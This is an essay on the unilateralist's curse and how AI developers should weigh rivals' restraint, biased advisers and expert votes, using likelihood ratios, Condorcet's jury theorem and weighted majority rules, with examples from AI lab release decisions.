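All the entrants support a harmful initiative at the highest price, but more than three quarters oppose it at the lowest, so a vote there would correctly reject it. A vote among capable actors is thus least reliable when a technology is new and expensive, which is also when those actors are fewest and easiest to assemble. By the time the vote is reliable, 69 organisations have to take part and abide by the result, and any one of the 16 that favour the initiative can defeat the agreement.

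Later entrants may be less careful than this suggests. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* predicts that without coordination they will vary widely in their beliefs, values and incentives, and that some will lack the market, regulatory or liability pressures that restrain others. It adds that, after entry, actors that take more risks may scale up their systems faster if spending on safety leaves less money for capabilities. The labs at the frontier could then be more willing to take risks than the field as a whole. However, the safety of different actors' systems can be correlated even without coordination, for example because they use similar methods, so each new entrant does not add a wholly separate chance of failure.

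A developer therefore has to count again for each initiative. Training a model like GPT-2 costs far less now than when the Brown University group replicated it in 2019. Many more people could launch such a model today, but hardly any of them could launch a new frontier model. A developer would be too cautious if it used last year's long list of actors for this year's model. Relying on this year's short list would make it too bold when deciding whether to publish a technique that many people can afford to use.

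### Whether people respond to the number of capable actors

An accurate count helps only if the developer acts on it. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people decide when any one of them can impose a risky event on everyone. Their eight main experiments had 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies had another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, while laypeople played games for money. In every case studied, those able to impose the event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

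People generally imposed the event too often. They went ahead when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable, because they did not want sole responsibility for an unexpectedly bad outcome. The tendency to impose was usually stronger, but fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

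One of the games involved two boxes, A and B, one of which contained a reward. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation from July 2025, reproduces its structure. The group must open B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each player gets a private hint about which box holds the reward. The hint's strength, between 51% and 100%, is the chance that it is correct. Before getting the hint, each player sets the minimum strength at which she would choose B.

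Baldava approximates the players' choices from the experimental data. The average threshold is about 76% in a group of three and rises by only 0.025 percentage points for each additional member, reaching about 78% in a group of 100. Raising the reward from one cent to a dollar has a much bigger effect, of 4.4 points. If the players were fully rational, the threshold should depend heavily on the size of the group and not at all on the size of the reward. The table shows the simulation's thresholds at the one-cent reward and how often they lead a group to open B when the reward is in A.

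| Group size | Players' average threshold | Rational threshold | Wrong openings: players | Wrong openings: rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 21% | 18% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% | 54% | 10% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 97% | 6% |

In groups of three, the players are about as cautious as they should be, but only by luck, since they hardly change their thresholds when the group grows. A handful of frontier labs is closer to these small groups, and the stakes of a launch are high enough for the fear of responsibility to make some difference. The danger grows as the cost of building the system falls and more labs become able to build it. A lab that was suitably cautious with two rivals would need to become much stricter with nine, and nothing in the players' behaviour suggests that it would do so unprompted.

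Experienced organisations may do better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational behaviour among firms bidding in federal auctions. It also cites jury experiments by Guarnaschelli and colleagues from 2000, in which individual jurors did take account of what a unanimity rule implied about the other jurors' views, although the theory predicted the juries' overall verdicts less well. AI labs are firms too, with expert staff and time to think. But a firm that overpays in an auction loses its own money and can learn from the loss before the next sale. If a lab launches a harmful model, much of the harm falls on other people, and the mistake may not be apparent for a long time. A lab is therefore unlikely to learn the right threshold from experience, and would do better to calculate it before each launch from an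 up-to-date count of its rivals.

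## What restraint reveals, given an actor's abilities and incentives

A developer that has counted its rivals accurately still has to decide how far their restraint should change its mind. One lab may have tested a model for months and then shelved it, while another never had the chips to train one. From outside, they look the same because neither has launched. How much each lab's restraint should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the restraint if the initiative is harmful, divided by its probability if the initiative is beneficial.

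A ratio of 1 means that the actor would have held back equally often whether or not the initiative was harmful, so its restraint is no evidence. A ratio of 3 triples the odds that the initiative is harmful. A developer that starts with even odds should then put them at 3 to 1, a 75% chance of harm. If a second actor judged independently and its restraint also has a ratio of 3, the ratios multiply to 9 and the chance of harm rises to 90%. If both actors relied on the same safety study, the second actor's restraint would raise the chance by less.

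### When one's own choice is decisive

The same multiplication gives the figure of under 4% for the five scientists who could each publish a potentially dangerous paper. The odds of harm start even. Each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time, so an unfavourable impression multiplies those odds by 3 and a favourable one divides them by 3.

Suppose one scientist has a favourable impression and the other four hold back because theirs are unfavourable. Their restraint has a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Her own impression divides that by 3, which leaves odds of 27 to 1 that publication is harmful. The chance that it would do good is 1 in 28, or 3.6%. For n actors whose impressions are right with probability a, the chance is

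1 / (1 + (a / (1 − a))^(n − 2))

With two actors, the other actor's restraint exactly cancels the favourable impression, leaving a 50% chance that acting is good. That chance falls to 25% with three actors and 10% with four. Less accurate impressions are weaker evidence, so at 60% accuracy the chance is still 23% with five actors.

The scientist can make this calculation before she knows what the others will do, because her choice matters only if all of them hold back. The opposite assumption applies when a single actor can block a joint action. If five labs must all sign an agreement to pause and one is about to refuse, its refusal matters only if the other four would sign. By the reasoning of Bostrom and colleagues, that lab should assume it is the most pessimistic of the five about the agreement.

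Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out the full calculation, because human minds are limited and the value of a real initiative can seldom be put as a single number. A rough ratio is still useful, because a developer may well be able to tell 1 from 20 even if it can't tell 4 from 5.

### Whether the actor could have acted

An actor that was unable to take the initiative, or never thought of it, was certain to hold back. Let q be the probability that an actor was able to act and considered doing so. If its impression is right 75% of the time, the ratio for its restraint is

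(1 − 0.25q) / (1 − 0.75q)

The last column of the table applies this to a developer with a favourable impression that sees four others holding back.

| Probability that each actor was able and considered it | Ratio for one actor's restraint | Chance that the initiative is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 71% |

Based only on its own impression, the developer would put the chance at 75%. The restraint of four other labs therefore gives it almost no reason to reconsider if they probably never considered the idea, but it should hold back if all four certainly did.

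This also deals with a puzzle about auctions. Armstrong points out that the participants who valued an item less than the winner did may include everyone in the world with any interest in it. If each of them counted fully, no purchase would look sensible, and neither would acting on any new idea, since nearly everyone on Earth has failed to act on it. But most of them never considered it. A thousand organisations that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of both being able to act and considering it have a combined ratio of about 1.65, compared with 3 for a single lab that certainly considered the idea and declined.

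Multiplying in this way assumes that each lab's inability is independent of the others'. If there is an even chance that a chip shortage stopped all four labs at once, their joint restraint has a ratio of 1.3, rather than the 3.8 it would have if their obstacles were unrelated. Before a developer treats the inactivity of several rivals as reassuring or alarming, it should check whether a single obstacle could explain it.

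### Pressure to act and readiness to object

Incentives can matter more than ability. As in the earlier examples, suppose an initiative's true value V* is either −1 or +1, and actors' estimates of it have errors with a standard deviation of 1. A neutral actor goes ahead if its estimate is above 0. An actor under pressure to go ahead, perhaps from investors, does so if its estimate is above −1. An actor disposed to object goes ahead only if its estimate is above +1. For an actor that can't build the model, "going ahead" means approving of the launch and "restraint" means objecting to it.

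| Actor | Restraint if harmful | Restraint if beneficial | Ratio for restraint | Ratio for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure to act | 50% | 2.3% | 22 | 0.51 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 0.19 |
| Disposed to object | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 |

The actor under pressure almost never passes up a beneficial initiative, so if it holds back, something has probably alarmed it. The actor disposed to object turns down half of all beneficial initiatives, so its objection is only weak evidence of harm. Its approval is much stronger evidence of benefit, because it is 22 times as likely to approve a beneficial initiative as a harmful one.

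All three actors in the table have equally good information, so the difference in what their restraint reveals comes entirely from what each would have preferred to do.

### Calvert on biased advisers

The political scientist Randall Calvert reached a similar conclusion about advice in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). He showed that, in some reasonable circumstances, a rational decision maker should seek out advice that leans towards what she already believes, even if it is no easier to get and she doesn't value it for its own sake. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to three historical foreign policy decisions and explained that biased advice is useful because an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

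Suppose a developer puts the odds that its model is beneficial at 10 to 1, and thinks that wrongly launching it would be as bad as missing the benefit. If a neutral actor objects, the odds fall to 10 to 5.3, and the developer should still launch. If an enthusiast with the same information objects, the odds fall to 10 to 22, and the developer should hold back, so only the enthusiast's opinion can change the decision. For a developer that starts out 10 to 1 against its model, a habitual critic is the useful adviser, because the critic's approval would turn the odds in the model's favour.

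People seem to grasp only part of this. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, had 201 participants in the United States guess the colour of a ball that a computer drew from an urn of blue and red balls. Before guessing, each participant could consult one of two experts. An expert told the truth when informed and otherwise named its favourite colour. A report of "red" from the expert that favoured blue was therefore certain to be true.

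When both experts were equally reliable and most balls were blue, participants sensibly chose, in 66% to 70% of decisions, the expert who favoured blue. In another version, 80% of the balls were blue and the expert who favoured red was more reliable. Consulting that expert could not usefully change anyone's guess, because the ball was still more likely to be blue even after a report of "red". Participants still consulted that expert about three quarters of the time. A confident developer makes the same mistake if it invites one respected critic to comment on a launch but would overrule any objection the critic raised.

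Calvert's result can mislead a developer. The enthusiast in the table approves half of all harmful initiatives, and the case for consulting it holds only if the developer's initial confidence is justified. If that confidence is misplaced, the developer will pick an adviser who usually agrees and will count the agreement as a successful check.

A surprising judgement can also be wrong. Rotblat had vowed to tell nobody about the nuclear chain reaction. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. A colleague who knew of his reluctance could reasonably have taken his change of mind as strong evidence that Britain needed a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues recount that Rotblat later concluded he had overestimated the German nuclear threat.

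### A rival that gives up revenue, and one short of computing power

A rival lab that could have launched a profitable model but did not resembles the actor under pressure in the table. If the rival had no other reason to wait, the ratio of 22 should lead most developers to defer, but even a small chance of another reason would lower the ratio sharply.

If there is a 10% chance that the rival lacked the computing power to serve the model to customers, the ratio for its restraint drops from 22 to 4.6. If the chance is 50%, the ratio drops to 1.5. It drops this much because a lab under commercial pressure rarely chooses to hold back a beneficial model, so even a slight chance of a shortage accounts for most of the cases in which it appears to have done so. For a neutral lab, a 10% chance of a shortage lowers the ratio much less, from 5.3 to 3.5.

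Observers have offered different explanations for Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that sceptics suspected the company could not handle the demand, while Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the caution may be justified, but adds that a company with a better model than its competitors has little to lose by waiting and may gain from the publicity. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributed slower releases at Anthropic and OpenAI to political pressure, according to *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

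Any of these could be true even if Anthropic sincerely judged the model dangerous. A rival doesn't need to prove one of them before discounting the restraint, and Anthropic's sincerity alone does not restore the full ratio. The size of the discount depends on how likely Anthropic would have been to restrict the model even if a general release had been safe. A rival could look for evidence on this, such as whether Anthropic had spare computing capacity at the time or had already turned down paying customers for other models.

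### A safety organisation that objects to every release

If a safety organisation would object to any release, its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, however expert its staff are. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's work with a model of advisers whose attitudes to a project are known. In the model, an adviser cannot send a credible message if she is so hostile to the project, or so keen on it, that no fact could change her mind.

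Less extreme critics can be worth ignoring too. In a numerical version of Letterie and Swank's model, the uncertain part of a project's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and +1, and a policymaker already leans in favour by 0.2. Her adviser objects whenever the uncertain part is below 0.7. When the adviser objects, that part averages −0.15, so the project is still worth +0.05 to the policymaker and she should go ahead. Letterie and Swank find that she learns most from an adviser whose leaning matches her own. If she also has to persuade a sceptical parliament, she may do better with an adviser closer to parliament's view. By the same logic, a developer may not learn most from the reviewer whose approval would most reassure the public.

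A developer can use an organisation's record to put a rough upper limit on its ratio. Suppose an organisation objects to 95% of releases and half of all releases are harmful. Even if it objects to every harmful release, it must also object to 90% of the beneficial ones, so the ratio for an objection is at most about 1.1. If harmful releases are much more common than that, the same record could come from a careful judge, so the record alone does not show whether the organisation is hard to please or has mostly seen harmful releases.

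None of this applies to the organisation's arguments. If the organisation reports that a model helped testers plan an attack, the developer can repeat the test, and the result is evidence regardless of who first obtained it.

### A government with a stake in the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when self-interest would lead superpowers to stop developing superintelligence. In its model, a moratorium becomes possible once the harm from losing control of such a system exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. A government that led the race and stopped anyway would therefore reveal that it thought the danger was very large. Its restraint deserves a high ratio for the same reason as that of a lab that gives up revenue.

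A government that is behind gives up less by stopping than the leader does, and it gains more if the leader stops. Its call for a pause is therefore weaker evidence of danger, closer to the habitual critic's objection. A leading government that keeps racing offers a developer little reassurance, because in the table an actor under pressure goes ahead with half of all harmful initiatives.

Governments may also disagree with a developer about what counts as harm. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish policy issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree, from those that depend on values, where they could not. Voters can't always tell which kind they face, and in Cowen and Sutter's model only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable. A hawkish government that accepted limits on AI could send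 a similarly credible signal about the risks. But if it accepted them to protect its hold on power from AI, its restraint would show what it values and very little about whether the AI model would harm anyone else.

Acting out of character can also benefit an actor. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, identify conditions under which a governing party's electoral prospects improve the more atypical its policy is. If a government or a lab expects to win trust by surprising people with its caution, it has a motive for caution besides the danger, so its surprising caution is weaker evidence of danger than it appears.

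### Statements and acts

So far, restraint has mostly meant not launching. An actor usually gives up less by saying that nobody should launch. A rival that would profit from a developer's delay has an incentive to recommend one whatever it thinks of the model. Its recommendation may therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning that the rival would be about as likely to make it if the model were safe as if it were dangerous.

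Economists call messages "cheap talk" when sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and such messages are sometimes honest. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who picks a number using her own evidence and her advisers' reports. Each adviser wants a number that differs from the leader's ideal by a fixed amount, his bias. He tells the truth if a lie would move her decision by more than twice his bias, because the lie would leave the decision further from the number he wants. Suppose the right answer lies between 0 and 1 and everyone's evidence is equally good. A lone adviser is then honest if his bias is no more than 0.125. When a second adviser also reports honestly, each message moves the decision less, which makes lying safer and lowers the limit to 0.1. The leader may therefore do better to drop a loyal but poorly informed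 adviser to keep a well-informed one honest. Similarly, a developer that polls a dozen organisations could get less candid answers than one that consults two.

In *Advice versus choice*, Dana and Cain reviewed the psychology of advice and concluded that advisers with no financial motive to the contrary tend to urge more caution on others than they would choose for themselves. Making advisers accountable or having them disclose conflicts of interest can make their advice worse. Suppose a neutral academic would launch a model on any estimate above 0 but would advise somebody else to launch only above 0.5. The ratio for the academic's objection is then 3.0, compared with 5.3 if the academic had the same model and declined to launch it.

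Costs can make a statement more believable. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described four kinds of costly signal in AI. An actor can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, for example on testing facilities. It can commit to paying in instalments, for example through continuing verification. It can also bear costs up front that it may later recover, for example by investing in AI models that are easier to interpret.

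When judging a particular initiative, how much an actor gives up matters less than whether it would have done so anyway. A lab that builds an expensive testing centre shows that it takes safety seriously in general, but it would probably have built the centre whether or not its rival's next model was harmful, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Withholding a finished product is more informative. Anthropic gave up early revenue by holding back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable one. In 2026, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, which required them to give up little, whereas Anthropic delayed a training run to strengthen its safeguards (第一财经, *“模型太强而不敢发布”？*, 2026).

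Even a promise that requires sacrifice can mislead if the actor would gain more by breaking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could feign restraint until it had overwhelming power, then break its word, so the prospect of an ordinary loss of reputation may not be enough to make the promise credible. The officials who made the promise may also have left office or changed their minds by the time it matters. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier when adversaries are unsure whether such power is attainable, because less reassurance is then needed to prevent a war.

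When a government stops a costly programme, its decision is evidence of what officials now think of the danger. A developer looking for a partner needs to know whether the government will still be holding back in two years, and the decision is much weaker evidence of that.

### Restraint that is itself deference

Suppose one lab shelves a model on its own judgement and three others follow without making their own assessment. A developer then sees four labs holding back on the basis of one judgement. If impressions are right 75% of the time, the labs' restraint is evidence against the model with a likelihood ratio of 3, rather than the 81 that four independent judgements would give. A developer with a favourable impression should put the chance that the model is good at 50%. If it mistook the four labs for independent judges, it would put the chance at 3.6% and might abandon a good model.

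Labs that correct for the unilateralist's curse produce a milder version of this problem. In the solution that *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* derives, each of the five scientists would act on a favourable impression only about 43% of the time. One scientist's restraint then has a ratio of 1.3, and the restraint of four has a combined ratio of 3. That exactly cancels the fifth scientist's favourable impression, as it must, because she would leave publication to chance only if the arguments were evenly balanced. Similarly, if five labs all use the stricter threshold of about 1.1 from the worked example, each lab's restraint has a ratio of 1.8, compared with 5.3 for a lab that simply follows its own estimate.

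The more widely labs defer to one another, the less each can learn from the others' inaction. This matters more as withholding models becomes customary. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), which summarises a TIME article, describes leading companies increasingly restricting their most capable models because of concerns about cybersecurity and biology. A company that now follows this custom reveals less about its own assessment than the first company to restrict a model did.

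Labs can avoid much of this loss by sharing their estimates as well as observing one another's decisions. A lab that holds back can still say it thinks the model would do more good than harm. Others can then count that estimate instead of taking the lab's inaction as a sign that it thinks otherwise. Bostrom and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs can't go on disagreeing once they know one another's estimates and all know that they know. They doubt that real decision makers meet those conditions, but two labs don't need to reach agreement to learn whether the other is holding back out of deference or because it expects harm.

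### When motives are unknown

A developer often can't tell whether a silent rival was under pressure to launch or wanted a reason not to. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013), a mathematical study of political media, finds that biased sources are less informative when voters don't know which way the sources lean. A voter who knows that a source shares her preferences can do well by simply believing it.

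When a developer doesn't know which kind of actor a rival is, it has to average the probabilities of restraint first and then divide. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be an actor under pressure, with a ratio of 22, or an actor disposed to object, with a ratio of 2. The average probability of restraint is 74% if the initiative is harmful and 26% if it is beneficial, which gives a ratio of 2.8. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 12. That is too high because actors disposed to object hold back more often, so a rival that holds back is probably one of them.

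The developer that started with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of its model should therefore hold back if even one rival declined to launch, provided that rival was known to be under pressure to launch and to have no other motive for declining. If the developer can't tell why its rivals declined, three of them would have to do so independently before the odds turned against the model.

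## Whether to include the less informed

Actors that want the same thing can still differ in how often they are right. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a vote on an initiative might include everyone "whose capacity to evaluate the initiative passes some threshold of epistemic competence", but they do not suggest how high the threshold should be. If it is high, a developer hears only from a few specialists, who may all be making the same mistake, while a low threshold can let people who know little about AI outvote those who have tested the model. A developer that can estimate how accurate people are does better to give less accurate people less weight than to use a threshold.

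### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for including many people rests on a theorem that the mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member independently has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Larger groups are then more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and their chance of being right approaches 100% as they grow. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group of 101.

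Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as, in a sense, the obverse of this theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the true value, but its highest estimate tends to rise further above that value. When any member can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects the claim that large groups are nearly certain to be right, because votes usually have common causes. Two people who vote in secret and have never met may still have read the same report, and if the report is misleading, both will probably be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and prove a theorem that doesn't assume it, in which large groups are fallible but still more reliable than small ones. When members share evidence, even a huge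 group can be no more reliable than that evidence.

Suppose a safety test of a new model is sound 90% of the time. Reviewers who read the results are each right 70% of the time when the test is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. One reviewer is then right 66% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel is right 90% of the time. Adding a thousand more reviewers of the same test would not raise that figure, but a second test of a different kind could.

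The wording of the question matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people find it hard to recognise a very specific truth, such as that global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. If a developer asks a panel whether its model will contribute to one particular disaster, most members will say no, even in the rare case where it will. The developer would learn more by asking whether the launch is likely to do any serious harm.

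### When equal votes hurt

Condorcet also assumed that everyone is equally competent. Suppose that one judge is right 80% of the time, and that two others, each right 60% of the time, join her. All three judge independently and have one vote each. The majority is right if the expert is right and at least one of the others agrees with her, or if the expert is wrong and both of the others are right:

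0.8 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.744

The group is right 74% of the time, so the expert would have done better alone.

The trouble is that the votes are equal. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it. The answer is a weighted majority vote. If someone is right with probability p, the weight of that person's vote should be proportional to

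log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 1.39 and each weaker judge's is 0.41. It takes four weaker judges who agree to overrule the expert, because three have a combined weight of only 1.22 and four have 1.62. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so that person's approval counts against an initiative.

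Each weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of that judge's verdict. The ratio is 4 for the expert and 1.5 for a weaker judge.

The table shows how often the group is right as more weaker judges join the expert.

| Weaker judges added | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 74% | 80% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% |
| 12 | 81% | 84% |
| 20 | 85% | 87% |

If all votes count equally, the group needs twelve weaker judges before it does better than the expert alone. Adding members never makes the group less accurate when votes are weighted correctly, because at worst the new votes change nothing.

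If votes have to be equal, a competence threshold makes sense, but its level depends on who is already in the group. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, show that two new members improve a group if their combined weight exceeds that of any existing member. To improve on an expert who is right 80% of the time, the two newcomers would each have to be right more than two thirds of the time. If the expert were right 90% of the time, they would each have to be right more than 75% of the time. In some groups, weighting has the same effect as exclusion. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* shows when the weighted rule amounts to a simple majority vote among the most competent members. The expert with two weaker judges is such a case, since the weighted rule always follows the expert.

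According to *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, the weights are optimal only if the members' abilities are known, their preferences are identical, they vote independently, and the two options are symmetric. The options are seldom symmetric in a launch decision. Suppose a developer starts with even odds and thinks that launching a harmful model would be three times as bad as missing out on a beneficial one. It should launch only if the odds that the model is beneficial are better than 3 to 1. The expert's approval raises the odds to 4 to 1, but an objection from one weaker judge lowers them to 2.7 to 1, so the developer should hold back. A judge who could never outvote the expert can therefore still change the decision when the expert's approval raises the odds only slightly above the threshold.

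Abilities are seldom known exactly either. Suppose one member of a panel of three is reputed to be right 80% of the time, and the other two are right 60% of the time. If the reputation is deserved, always following that member gives the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 74% for equal voting. If the member is no better than the others, following that member is right 60% of the time, compared with 65% for equal voting. The two possible losses are similar, so the developer should follow the supposed expert if the chance that the reputation is deserved is above about 46%. If it has no idea who is more accurate, it should weight everyone equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that any proxy for competence can mislead, since people without a university education, for example, may judge a question as well as those with one. Measured forecasting records are better evidence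 where they exist.

### Whether the uninformed should abstain

Nobody assigns weights in an ordinary vote, but people who know little can get some of the benefit of weighting by abstaining. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, give an example in which voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. At least one voter knows the cost. The others think there is a 90% chance that it is high, in which case everyone would prefer the status quo.

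Suppose all the uninformed voters choose the status quo. One of their votes can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative, and the informed do so only if the alternative's cost is low. An uninformed vote for the status quo therefore changes the result only when it is a mistake. If all the uninformed voted for the alternative instead, each of them would want to switch back. They do best to abstain, even though they are 90% sure which option is better and voting is free.

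The same could happen with an AI model. Suppose three people have tested it and know whether it is harmful. Eight others haven't tested it and think it is 90% likely to be beneficial. If all eleven vote on their beliefs, the eight approve the launch whatever the testers found, and the group is wrong 10% of the time. If the eight abstain, the group is always right.

Abstaining isn't always best for uninformed voters if some other voters would support one side whatever the facts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call these other voters partisans. When one side has more partisans, some of the uninformed should vote for the other side to cancel out the surplus. If a panel contained more people committed to launching than to stopping, a neutral outsider who knew nothing about the model could improve the panel's decision by voting against the launch.

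The argument for abstention is less convincing once knowledge comes in degrees. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, informed voters know the truth for certain and uninformed voters have only the information that everyone shares. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) lets people's accuracy vary continuously, and finds that people with moderate knowledge should still vote, even in a very large electorate where almost everybody could count on thousands of others knowing more. If accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the people who vote are the 59% who are right more than about 71% of the time. Average accuracy is 75%, so some of these voters know less than average. One reason they should vote is that a single vote matters only when the result is nearly tied, and a near tie means that surprisingly many of the better informed have made a mistake.

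How much someone needs to know also depends on the question. In another of McMurray's examples, even the best-informed voter is right only 51% of the time, and people should vote if their accuracy is above about 50.3%. Questions about the long-term effects of a new kind of AI model may be closer to this example than to one with infallible testers, so a developer has less reason to tell outsiders to keep quiet on those questions.

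Abstention is a crude form of weighting in which every vote counts fully or not at all. If all the weaker judges in the table abstained, the group would be right 80% of the time, no matter how many there were. This is as good as weighting when there are two weaker judges, but seven percentage points worse when there are twenty. An outsider who knows a little should therefore give an opinion, say how confident it is, and let the developer weight that opinion.

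### Opinions that overlap

Accuracy weights are correct only for people who judge independently. Suppose that n people each make an estimate, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The error in their average then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions, meaning how many independent ones the group is worth:

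m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| People | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

However large the group becomes, its effective number never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand opinions are worth five.

AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and rely on the same benchmarks, so their errors are bound to overlap. A correlation of 0.2 does not require much conformity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic model in which each person copies an opinion leader with some probability. If followers copy the leader 45% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the correlation between any two followers' opinions is about 0.2. The opinions of a thousand researchers could therefore carry only as much information as five independent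 opinions, even if each researcher judged independently more than half the time.

A strong reason to include people who know less is that their errors may be independent of the experts' errors. Suppose a developer has heard from a thousand AI researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. It can consult either another thousand researchers or ten people from a different field, such as hospital safety, whose errors also have a correlation of 0.2 with one another but none with the researchers' errors. The second thousand researchers would add only 0.01 to the effective number of opinions. The ten outsiders would add 3.6 if they were as accurate as the researchers, and 0.9 even if their typical error were twice as large. To get this benefit, the developer has to weight the two groups separately, because in a single head count the ten outsiders would make up only 1% of the total and hardly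 affect it.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the number of experts on each side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warns laypeople against simply counting them, because followers who repeat whatever a leader says add nothing to the leader's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not generally true. A researcher who adopts a colleague's conclusion only after checking it, and would have rejected a bad one, adds some evidence. The overlap between two opinions therefore depends on whether people have read one another's work and how critically they read it.

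AI labs tend to make similar errors because they use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, five labs provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones. This weakens the unilateralist's curse but also makes voting a less effective remedy. With V* = −1, the chance that at least one of the five wrongly favours going ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. The chance that a majority wrongly favours it rises from 3% to about 11%, because the labs are more likely to make the same mistake.

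Discussion increases overlap too, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it usually makes each person's judgement more accurate. A developer can get some of both advantages by asking its advisers to write down their judgements before they talk. It can then see how far apart they started and how far the discussion moved them.

### Who judges competence

Somebody has to decide how accurate each person is, and that is hard for anyone who knows less than the people being assessed. Goldman considers a layperson faced with two experts who disagree. The layperson can't settle the question directly but has five kinds of indirect evidence:

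- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people qualified to assess the two experts think of them, including any credentials they have awarded
- signs of self-interest or bias
- each expert's record on earlier questions

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the most useful of these. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Some predictions about AI can be checked in the same way, such as a prediction that a model will pass a certain test by a certain date. But waiting to see whether AI causes a predicted catastrophe would give the answer too late to be useful.

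*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical question themselves, but also doubts that they can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing the experts. A developer has an advantage over Goldman's layperson on questions about its own model, since it has technical staff and test results, but it may be a layperson itself on questions about biological weapons or the job market.

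A developer with plenty of expertise faces a different problem, because it is a party to the dispute and tends to judge its critics by whether they agree with it. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen proposes a rule against this, called Independence, which says that in deciding how seriously to take another person's belief about a question, one should not rely on the reasoning behind one's own initial belief about it. The rule is meant to block the reply that since P is true, anyone who denies P is mistaken, so their disagreement is no reason to reconsider.

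His main example is two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records at this, but one gets $43 and the other gets $45. The first friend can't reasonably dismiss the second's answer by redoing the same sum and noting that $45 is wrong. She should think the two answers are about equally likely to be right.

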